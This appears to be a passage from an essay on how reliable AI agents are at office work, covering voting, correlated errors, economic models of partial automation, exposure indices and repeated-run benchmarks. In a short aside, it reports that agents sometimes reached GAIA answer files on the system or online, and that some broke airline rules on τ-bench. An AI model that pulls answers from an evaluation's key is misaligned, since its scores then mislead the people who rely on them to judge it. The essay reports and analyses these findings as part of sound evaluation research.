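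If a dependable test can check the finished result, the agent can try again after a failure, as Agent B could in the earlier example. That example assumed independent attempts, but real attempts are much less independent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) let agents retry tasks in ordinary desktop software up to five times, telling them only whether they had passed. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 70.2% to 73.2%. GPT-5 would have reached 99% if each attempt at every task had an independent 57.6% chance of success.

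Telling the agents what they had got wrong worked better, raising the rates to 73.0% and 77.4%. Many of the instructions were ambiguous, and an agent that has misread a request may misread it again. But the feedback was based on the benchmark's marking scheme, and an office would need someone who knew the right result to give similar feedback.

Voting requires no such knowledge. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, three attempts are all correct 72.9% of the time and exactly two are correct 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Voting helps most when the agent votes on each step. If each attempt at a step is correct 99% of the time, a majority of three raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 97%. If the agent instead voted only on the results of three full runs, at least two of the three would be wrong about 70% of the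 time.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would have practically no chance of completing it unaided.

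The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and made fresh calls for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software collected answers for each move until one had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because they were often a sign of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

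If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of finishing without error, a lead of two votes is enough for a thousand steps, and a lead of three is enough for a million.

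The method depends on features of the puzzle that most office work lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide what to do. The model can work out the next move from the position of the disks alone, whereas an employee halfway through a tax dispute relies on months of letters and phone calls. The software can also check whether two moves are identical, but two good replies to an angry client will rarely match word for word, so somebody would have to judge whether they are equivalent. The method also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step.

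Even in a puzzle, voting can fail if the model gets some steps wrong more often than right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar voting method on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed those mistakes. With voting, the model never completed the 195-move solution for 13 pieces on each side. Its success rate rose to 76% when the researchers had it work out several moves ahead and combined forecasts made from neighbouring positions. Splitting the task into isolated steps had removed the context the model needed to notice its own mistakes.

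### Shared blind spots

Voting corrects random slips, but it can't correct a mistake that every voter makes. In Meyerson and colleagues' preliminary tests, two runs of the same model on 10,000 moves never went wrong on the same move. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found almost the opposite when they collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions were correct. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A majority of three such votes was barely better than a single vote.

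Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. For voters with accuracy p and correlation ρ, Li and Hai derive the error rate that remains however many of them vote:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a given value. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, about 4.9% of decisions would still be wrong, compared with 2.8% for three independent voters.

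Better models' errors aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. Weaker open-weight models made quite different errors from these three, but a panel that included them was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%.

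Professional questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The weaker models probably account for some of that gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't select a right answer that only a few models give.

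*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can still outperform AI systems trained specifically to check reasoning. The remaining errors came largely from habits the models shared. One chemistry question asked for a compound's enthalpy of formation, the energy change when it forms from its elements. All four models gave the figure per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the correct answer was per gram. Similarly, four agents doing office work might all apply the usual tax rule to a client with an exemption.

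Catalini and colleagues' doubts about using one AI system to check another are therefore well founded for questions of judgement, but less so for routine steps where errors are random. A firm gets more independent evidence from a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as comparing a ledger with the bank's records. Bookkeeping has many such checks, so agents could become reliable at long bookkeeping tasks well before they can give legal advice unsupervised.

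## Why one unreliable task can keep a whole job in human hands

Firms hire people for whole jobs, not for single tasks. If a firm can trust an agent with its accountants' ledgers but not with their advice to clients, the effect on the accountants depends on how those tasks fit together. Two economic theories published in 2026 differ on what a firm will do with a task that AI does badly.

### Tasks whose qualities multiply

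Both theories draw on a model from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The model's name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because low temperatures made one of them, a seal called an O-ring, malfunction.

In the model, a product requires n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does it. A q of 95% could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who takes 5% off the value of every product. Leaving out capital, expected output is

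n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where B is the output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Tasks like these are quality complements, because poor work on one lowers the value of good work on all the others. Quantity can't make up for quality, since a restaurant gains nothing by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

An unreliable task does more damage when the other tasks are done well. If nine workers each achieve 98%, every percentage point lost on the tenth task lowers the product's value by 0.83 points, compared with only 0.13 points if they each achieve 80%. Kremer used this to explain why firms with good staff bid the most for more good staff. By the same logic, those firms have the most to lose from an unreliable agent.

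The same multiplication applies within a single job. Suppose a worker does ten tasks, each at 98% quality, and the finished work has 82% of its full value. If the firm gives one of those tasks to an agent that achieves only 80% quality, the value drops to 67%, almost a fifth less than the worker produced alone.

### What workers do with the time they save

The worker now has some free time, and *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds its model around how she uses it. She divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks, and the more time she spends on a task, the better she does it. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a given quality. If the firm rents one, she spreads her hours over her remaining tasks and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

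| | Quality of the tenth task | Quality of the other nine | Value of the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker does all ten tasks | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| AI does one, freed time unused | 80% | 98% | 67% |
| AI does one, freed time improves the rest | 80% | 99% | 73% |
| Break-even for the AI | 89% | 99% | 82% |

The break-even quality is well below the worker's own 98%, so an agent can be worse than a person at a task and still improve the finished work. In the earlier threshold formula, a firm could accept a less accurate agent because it was cheaper. The focus mechanism lowers the required accuracy further, even without counting savings on wages.

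The size of this allowance depends on how much people improve when they have more time. In the version that Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, quality is proportional to hours. If AI takes over k of n tasks at quality θ, the finished work improves when

θ^k × (q × n/(n − k))^(n − k) > q^n

If AI takes over one of ten tasks, it needs only 39% of the worker's original quality on that task to break even. That figure is plausible for work that keeps improving with effort, such as preparing for a negotiation. For work that staff already do almost perfectly, extra time can't add much, and the 89% in the table is a better guide.

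Each task is harder to automate than the one before. In the same version, the AI needs 82% of the worker's original quality at the sixth task and 250% at the ninth, because by then she spends half her day on each of her two remaining tasks. The paper calls this a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 440*, a newsletter about AI research (Clark, 2026). But these percentages compare only the quality of the work. Automating the tenth task also lets the firm stop paying her, which may be worth some loss of quality.

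### All or nothing

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm can't decide about each task separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even while AI improves smoothly.

A small gain in AI quality can move a firm from automating none of its tasks to automating all of them. Suppose a perfect product is worth $100 and depends on two tasks. Staff do each at 80% quality, so the product sells for $64 (80% of 80% of $100). AI can do either task for $17. (The example ignores wages and freed time.) If the AI achieves 98% quality, the firm would have $61.40 left after automating one task and $62.04 after automating both, so it automates neither. If the AI achieves 99.5%, the firm would have $62.60 left after automating one and $65 after automating both, so it automates both. Automating just one task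 is not worthwhile at any level of AI quality.

Wages can have the same effect. Imas imagines that automating one more task costs a firm $10 million in software and reorganisation. If the job contains 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm spends the money and keeps paying the worker. If this is the last task, the firm spends the same amount but no longer has to pay the wage. A reader commenting on the post concludes that such jobs could become steadily more valuable and then vanish overnight. Many jobs would not necessarily vanish at the same time, since the last task differs from job to job.

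Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a different cause. People get better at a task partly by doing related ones, so they may keep doing tasks a machine could do in order to stay good at the ones it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

### Better pay for the tasks that remain

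The third result in *O-Ring Automation* is that labour income can rise when AI takes over part of a job. One extra point of quality on one of the worker's tasks adds 0.74 points to the value of the finished work if the agent in the table achieves 80%, and 0.91 points if it achieves 99%. Better AI therefore makes the worker's care more valuable, as long as the firm still needs her. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) had already derived a similar result in *The Remainder Effect*, in which automation raises the return to skill on the tasks that remain.

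The paper shows that income can rise under partial automation, not that it will. The economics blog Marginal Revolution went further, taking the paper as another sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. Gans is more cautious in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He writes that once a firm could credibly automate everything, the effect on pay becomes harder to predict, because the firm has an alternative to the worker even as her contribution grows.

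Higher pay can also go with fewer jobs. Gans gives an example, based on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, of an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. The clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and talks to clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls.

The worker's hours are also fixed in the model, which leaves the firm little choice about the freed time, but a real firm could cut the hours. Suppose the agent in the ten-task example achieves 95% and a perfect product is worth $100. Using the freed time to raise the other nine tasks from 98% to 99% adds about $7.60 to the value of each product. If a tenth of the labour cost is less than $7.60, the firm should keep the hours. If the extra time raised quality only to 98.2%, it would add about $1.50, and most firms would rather save the wages. The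 optimistic reading therefore depends on how much better people work when they have fewer things to do, which is assumed in the theory, not measured.

### When one check covers several steps

In *O-Ring Automation*, a task that AI does badly tends to stay with a person. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show how a firm might still sensibly give such a task to AI. They treat work as a series of steps in a fixed order. For example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain.

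If AI does a single step, a person must prompt it and check the result, and must repeat this until the result is right. With a success rate of q, that takes 1/q attempts on average. A chain needs a check only at the end, so its expected cost in human time is

(time to prompt and check the last step) ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no additional check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

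| Step | Human time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Average human time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to the person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of human time. If AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds on about 26% of attempts, but each attempt takes only 4 units of human time, so the average total is 15.6. Chaining only the second and third steps would take more human time than leaving the second to the person, 14.8 units instead of 10.4. In the full chain, the second step goes to AI, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time, because it lies between the final check and the first step, which takes a person a long time and which AI almost always gets right.

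The saving depends on the reviewer checking perfectly. About three quarters of the attempts in this example are wrong, so if a reviewer missed one wrong result in ten, 22% of the results they accepted would be wrong. The formula also holds only if a failed attempt wastes no more than the time spent checking it, and if each attempt is independent of the last. Agents often repeat their mistakes, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found when they let agents retry desktop tasks.

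The two theories lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about errors. In the O-ring model, an error on one task spoils the product, whereas in the chain model a person notices the error at the end and orders another attempt. Code that must pass a thorough test is closer to the chain model. A report based on the wrong year's sales figures is closer to the O-ring model, since it may look the same as a correct one. AI errors are therefore most likely to keep people in their jobs where nobody can spot those errors in the finished work.

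Kremer also considered work done in stages, and found that the most skilled people should do the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more value. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. A firm that lets AI do the early steps and has its best people finish the work would follow the same principle.

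### Why better AI may bring little at first

Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, general AI quality is a number from 0 to 1, and a workflow has one easy step and one hard one. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI, and the two steps take 14 units of human time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and human time falls to about 10.3 units. Above 0.92, AI does both steps as a chain, and human time falls to 4 units as quality approaches 1, so the last 0.08 of quality saves more time than all the earlier improvement.

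In this model, the firm reorganises suddenly at 0.92, but human hours don't drop suddenly, because the firm switches exactly when the two arrangements take the same amount of human time. After the switch, hours fall faster than before.

### What data on AI use show

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and matched them to records of what people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't give the order workers do their tasks in, so they used a language model to generate a likely order. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order.

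Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. In the O\*NET data, the average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task. In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, adjusted for differences between types of occupation or task, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference.

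The theory also predicts less AI use where the steps suited to AI are scattered, because they can't share a check. The catalogue of business processes supported this, but the O\*NET data showed no clear effect. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the catalogue's better record of task order. They stress that all these results are associations and don't prove cause. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the comparison missed. The data also count any use of Claude on a task, even by someone who checks every answer, so they don't show that firms let chains run unsupervised.

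### The trouble with exposure scores

Many forecasts of job losses start from an exposure index, which rates how much of each occupation AI could affect. For the best-known index, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering its quality, then added up the tasks in each occupation (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). In 2023 they estimated that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

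An occupation's AI exposure score is an average over its tasks, so it has the same weakness as an average benchmark score. It doesn't show whether the tasks AI can't do well are trivial or whether the whole job depends on them. Tasks are quality complements when doing one badly lowers the value of doing the others well. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement in jobs made up of such tasks, because one task that AI can't do well may protect the rest of the job from automation.

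The chain model implies that the error could be in either direction. In one of its examples, the same four steps appear in two orders, so any average over them is the same. AI does both of the easier steps when they are next to each other, but none of the four when a hard step separates the easier ones. An index could overstate automation in the second case and understate it in a workflow where AI takes over a step that it does badly.

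Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters. A management consultant, who analyses data, prepares slides, advises clients and coordinates a team, scores high on exposure to AI. A long-haul truck driver scores lower, but the job is mostly driving, so a company that automates driving saves the whole wage. The same reasoning suggests that an office worker who only enters data is at more risk than a consultant with the same exposure score.

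Researchers have begun to address these problems. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) acknowledges that AI may affect occupations with equal averages differently if their tasks form chains or bottlenecks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had seven AI models rate the exposure of almost 19,000 task-occupation pairs, with and without extra context that included instructions to reason about bottlenecks. The context mostly changed the overall level of the ratings and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. Better ratings of single tasks may not help much if the ratings lack information about how tasks depend on each other.

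AI's effect on a job also depends on which tasks it takes over. In a study of job postings in 39 countries, cited by Lund and colleagues, Klein Teeselink and Carey separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses. An exposure score doesn't distinguish between the two.

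### Giving the unreliable task to fewer people

The argument that one unreliable task protects a job depends on the job staying the same. Gans begins his essay with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Suppose ten lawyers each spend a tenth of their time advising clients, and AI becomes reliable at everything else. If clients want the same amount of advice, one lawyer could give all of it. The other nine would lose their jobs, even though AI couldn't do the whole job of any of them.

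The obstacle is the time it takes to hand work over. A lawyer advising on a case that someone else prepared must first learn its background. Suppose a firm has ten lawyers and enough advice work to fill one lawyer's time. If learning the background takes as long as giving the advice, the firm needs two lawyers. It would need all ten only if learning the background took nine times as long.

Demirer and colleagues build this trade-off into the long-run version of their model. They assume that a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, and that the firm pays that wage even for hours spent on simple tasks. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's pay while doing it. Giving that task to someone else would save on wages, but the lecture would have to stop while someone explained what needed wiping. AI reduces the skill and time that a task requires, which makes broad jobs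 cheaper. It can also favour narrow jobs by making handovers quicker, for instance by summarising what the last person did. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

According to another paper by Gans, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), automation splits a job when the machine has standard connections to the work around it, so that anyone can pick up its output. It can widen a job when only someone who knows the context can operate the machine. Even where the most expert job survives, the less expert role that used to include the automated task may disappear. A senior lawyer might keep her job while the paralegal who reviewed documents for her loses his. In another version of the abstract, Gans warns that exposure studies that ignore such changes can be wrong in either direction.

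### Whether customers buy more

The ten lawyers could all keep their jobs if clients bought ten times as much advice. Elasticity of demand measures how much more people buy when the price falls. Imas treats it and the number of tasks in a job as the two main influences on whether exposure leads to job losses. In his example, ten workers go from making one calculator a day each to making ten. The firm then needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it hires more workers if lower prices raise sales more than tenfold.

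If prices fall in proportion to the labour each unit requires, and elasticity is constant, employment changes by a factor of

(increase in productivity)^(elasticity − 1)

When productivity doubles, employment falls by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 41% if it is 1.5. Employment can therefore fall sharply while every remaining worker does a task that AI can't be trusted with.

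Bank tellers are the usual example of jobs surviving automation. In a passage that Clark quotes, *O-Ring Automation* attributes this to tellers moving from handling cash to dealing with customers. Gans notes that such reorganisation often coincides with growing demand, so the history of tellers can't show that the change in their work alone saved their jobs.

Lower prices probably raise demand much more for some kinds of office work than for others. Many people who now go without a lawyer could hire one if fees fell, but a company has to file only one set of annual accounts, however cheap accounting becomes.

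## Tests that repeat the same task

A firm that uses an agent for one task in a job will give it that task repeatedly. A benchmark that runs each task once can't show how consistently the agent will perform, so some researchers run every task several times, change the wording, and ask the agent how sure it is of its answer.

### Five runs, new wording and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or reading attached files, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the remaining 26.

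Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, with the model's randomness setting at zero if it had one. The researchers then changed the conditions. In one set of runs, they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reword each task in five ways, with abbreviations and typos to imitate real users. In another, a fifth of the agent's tool calls met a fault such as a time-out. In a third, the tools returned the same data in a different format, such as with dates written differently. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

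The main measure of consistency uses p, the share of a task's runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in one or four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in two or three. In the earlier example, Agent A, which fails only on two types of work, scores 1. Agent B, which can fail on any task, scores 0.36 over many runs. With only five runs, B would score about 0.49, because it would succeed in every run of some tasks by luck and appear more consistent than it is.

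Other metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the resources it uses from one run to the next. To measure robustness, the researchers divide the agent's average score under changed conditions by its normal score and cap the result at 1.

Two metrics assess the confidence ratings. Calibration measures whether the ratings match the results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination measures whether the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

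Discrimination matters more to a firm that wants to check only some of an agent's work. Suppose that an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and that its ratings for successes and for failures each follow a bell curve of the same width. The firm reviews the half of the work with the lower ratings. With a discrimination of 0.75, that half contains about 78% of the failures, and 91% of the unchecked work is correct. With a discrimination of 0.54, it contains about 55% of the failures, and 82% of the unchecked work is correct, barely more than the 80% the firm would expect if it chose which half to review at random.

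### What improved and what barely did

Rule-breaking fell the most, with the newest models breaking far fewer of the airline's rules than older ones. Severe violations were rare, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Calibration also improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Older agents were often confident about tasks they then failed. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. Most models' confidence ratings on τ-bench were no better than random numbers at separating tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

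Agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, where most scores were already close to 1. Surprisingly, they had more trouble with rewording. On τ-bench most of the leading models lost little when the wording changed, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while a GAIA agent can search the whole web and may start looking for the wrong thing and never correct itself.

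Outcome consistency remained low across the models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models have more ways to attempt a task, which makes their runs differ. Some of the smaller models may also fail the same tasks every time, which raises their consistency scores.

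### Does reliability lag behind average scores?

The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of progress raised average scores a lot but reliability only a little. The evidence is a single reliability score that weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. The score excludes rule-breaking, because averaging it in could hide rare disasters. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, lists the scores for all 15 agents. The least and most accurate agents compare as follows.

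| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Runs without a violation | 67% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The overall score has little room to rise, since an agent that fails five tasks in six already gets 0.69. The better agent has closed 76% of the gap to a perfect average score and 52% of the gap to perfect reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than it does on a chart of the raw scores.

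The weak agent's consistency is high because it fails most tasks every time, which the formula counts as perfect consistency. Ten of the other agents have average scores between 28% and 71%, and their outcome consistency is between 0.55 and 0.73. The four agents with average scores above 74% have consistency between 0.81 and 0.87. Consistency therefore rises clearly from the middling agents to the best, even though the worst and best agents have similar consistency.

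Some of that rise is unavoidable because an agent that almost always succeeds has to be consistent. For an agent with an average score of a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The best current agents are well above the minimum for their average scores, so their failures cluster on particular tasks and they resemble Agent A more than Agent B.

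Predictability has the opposite problem, because part of its improvement may come from better average scores alone. The researchers measure it with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose an agent rates its confidence at 90% on every task. If its average score rises from 16.7% to 80%, its Brier score rises from 0.32 to 0.83 and its calibration from 0.27 to 0.90, although its ratings still don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. In the tracker, the Brier score is 0.43 for the least accurate agent and 0.81 for the most accurate, and this gap accounts for about four fifths of the difference in their overall reliability. Discrimination, which an agent can't improve just by succeeding more often, is slightly lower in the more accurate agent.

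This arithmetic can't explain every gain in calibration. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so its ratings must have changed as well. But the index has a correlation of about 0.9 with the average score across the 15 agents, so it is weak evidence that reliability is separate from the average score and has lagged behind it. Discrimination provides better evidence, because its correlation with the average score is only about 0.5.

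The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. Each task is worth almost four percentage points, and an agent that averages 80% fails only about five, which is very few for judging whether it can foresee failure. Running each task five times shows whether the agent fails the same tasks again, but it doesn't add new kinds of task.

The researchers have also had to correct the study. An earlier version of the consistency formula wrongly gave a score of 0 to any task without five identical outcomes, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five was rated as inconsistent as one that succeeded three times. They also found that agents could sometimes access the GAIA answers in a file on the same system or in copies online. Missing software had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and the formula would have counted those repeated failures as perfect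 consistency. Princeton reports that the general trend held after the corrections, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

In late November 2026, the tracker still included no models released after May. The finding that reliability lags therefore covers only models up to GPT-5.5 and may not hold for newer ones.

### The researchers' replies

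Rabanser and colleagues also respond in an appendix to the objection, discussed above, that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They argue that agents will probably stay far from perfect on benchmarks because researchers keep designing harder ones. That is a good reason to keep measuring reliability in research, but it's less persuasive for office work. Processing an expense claim doesn't get harder when someone publishes a harder benchmark, so agents could become nearly perfect at routine work while still failing half of the latest test.

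They also point out that an agent may do very well on a benchmark's own wording but much worse when the wording changes slightly. This reply is stronger because a high average score doesn't rule out that problem.

The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas for an advertising campaign doesn't want the same ten every time. The researchers agree and suggest that users leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. In most clerical work, the agent should reach the same correct outcome every time, but it rarely matters whether it opens the invoice or the order first.

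### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a different test of repetition on 18 newer models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the exam can check whether a model that answers one version correctly also answers the others correctly.

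The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. In every family, they got at least one right answer in four attempts. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

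Independent errors would be enough to produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. The weaker models show more clearly how a lenient measure can hide inconsistency. One of them got at least one answer right in more than 98% of the families but was consistently right in fewer than 19%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. An agent that reads typed contracts may therefore be more dependable than one that reads scanned forms, charts or a crowded screen, even if both use the same model.

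The exam's questions were chosen because models had trouble with them, so models probably fail ordinary easy questions less often. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd. The best model still has trouble with about one in thirteen of these families, which Rojas takes to mean one in thirteen easy questions. The exam also uses single questions without tools, so that the results don't depend on other software. It therefore tests models rather than agents, which can go wrong in more ways.

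### Office software and office work

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web browsers, office programs and other desktop software. Over ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. It therefore never succeeded on about 22% and succeeded only some of the time on the remaining 42%. A firm could give the agent the 36% and keep the 22% for its staff, but the 42% are harder to assign because nobody can predict which attempts will succeed.

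The next table compares this study's results with the scores that *AI's Reliability Gap* lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on banking and tax work. The last column gives the score an agent would get if, like Agent B, it were equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Test and model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
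| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 3 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| OSWorld, Kimi 2.5 | 3 | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| τ-bench banking, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37% | 21% | 2% |
| TaxBench, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 78% | 29% | 29% |

In every test except TaxBench, the agents did much better than the figures in the last column, so they have a core of tasks they rarely fail. If the TaxBench figure comes from counted runs, tax work is a worrying exception, because agents there have a high average score but no core of tasks they complete dependably. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and their single-attempt scores are probably higher.

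The OSWorld researchers also investigated why an agent fails at a task it has already done. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so they removed this randomness from three smaller models. Two became more consistent, but the third became less so, and its rate of success in all three attempts fell from 22% to 17%. Even without randomness, each model succeeded in all three attempts much less often than in one. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen that were unrelated to the task, Claude's success in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%.

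Unclear instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the marking software would accept, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Claude's share rose from 61% to 67%, and Kimi's from 36% to 38%. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability therefore comes from the marking software rejecting reasonable guesses about vague requests.

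The remaining cause was that agents chose a different plan each time, and some plans were more fragile than others. The researchers took lessons from earlier runs, wrote them into a plan and had the agent follow it. After two rounds, GPT-5 rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi from 38% to 42%, but Claude fell from 67% to 66%. The researchers had to know which earlier runs had succeeded to write these plans, and a firm would know this only if somebody had checked the work.

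These results suggest that employers can make agents more reliable by writing clearer instructions and reusing methods that have worked, without waiting for better models. Firms with detailed written procedures would find this easiest. A new employee who gets a vague request can ask a colleague what it means, while an agent in most benchmarks has to guess.

### From a test to a workplace

Repeated tests are good at ruling out unreliable agents, but showing that an agent is reliable takes far more evidence. If an agent gives different answers to the same refund request in a test, a firm has no reason to expect it to be more consistent with real customers. An agent that succeeds at a task only 55% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing five runs out of five. In the earlier example where a mistake cost $10,000, an agent had to succeed 97.5% of the time to break even. To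 be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least that often, a firm would need to see it handle 119 typical cases without an error. For a 99.9% success rate, it would need to see almost 3,000.

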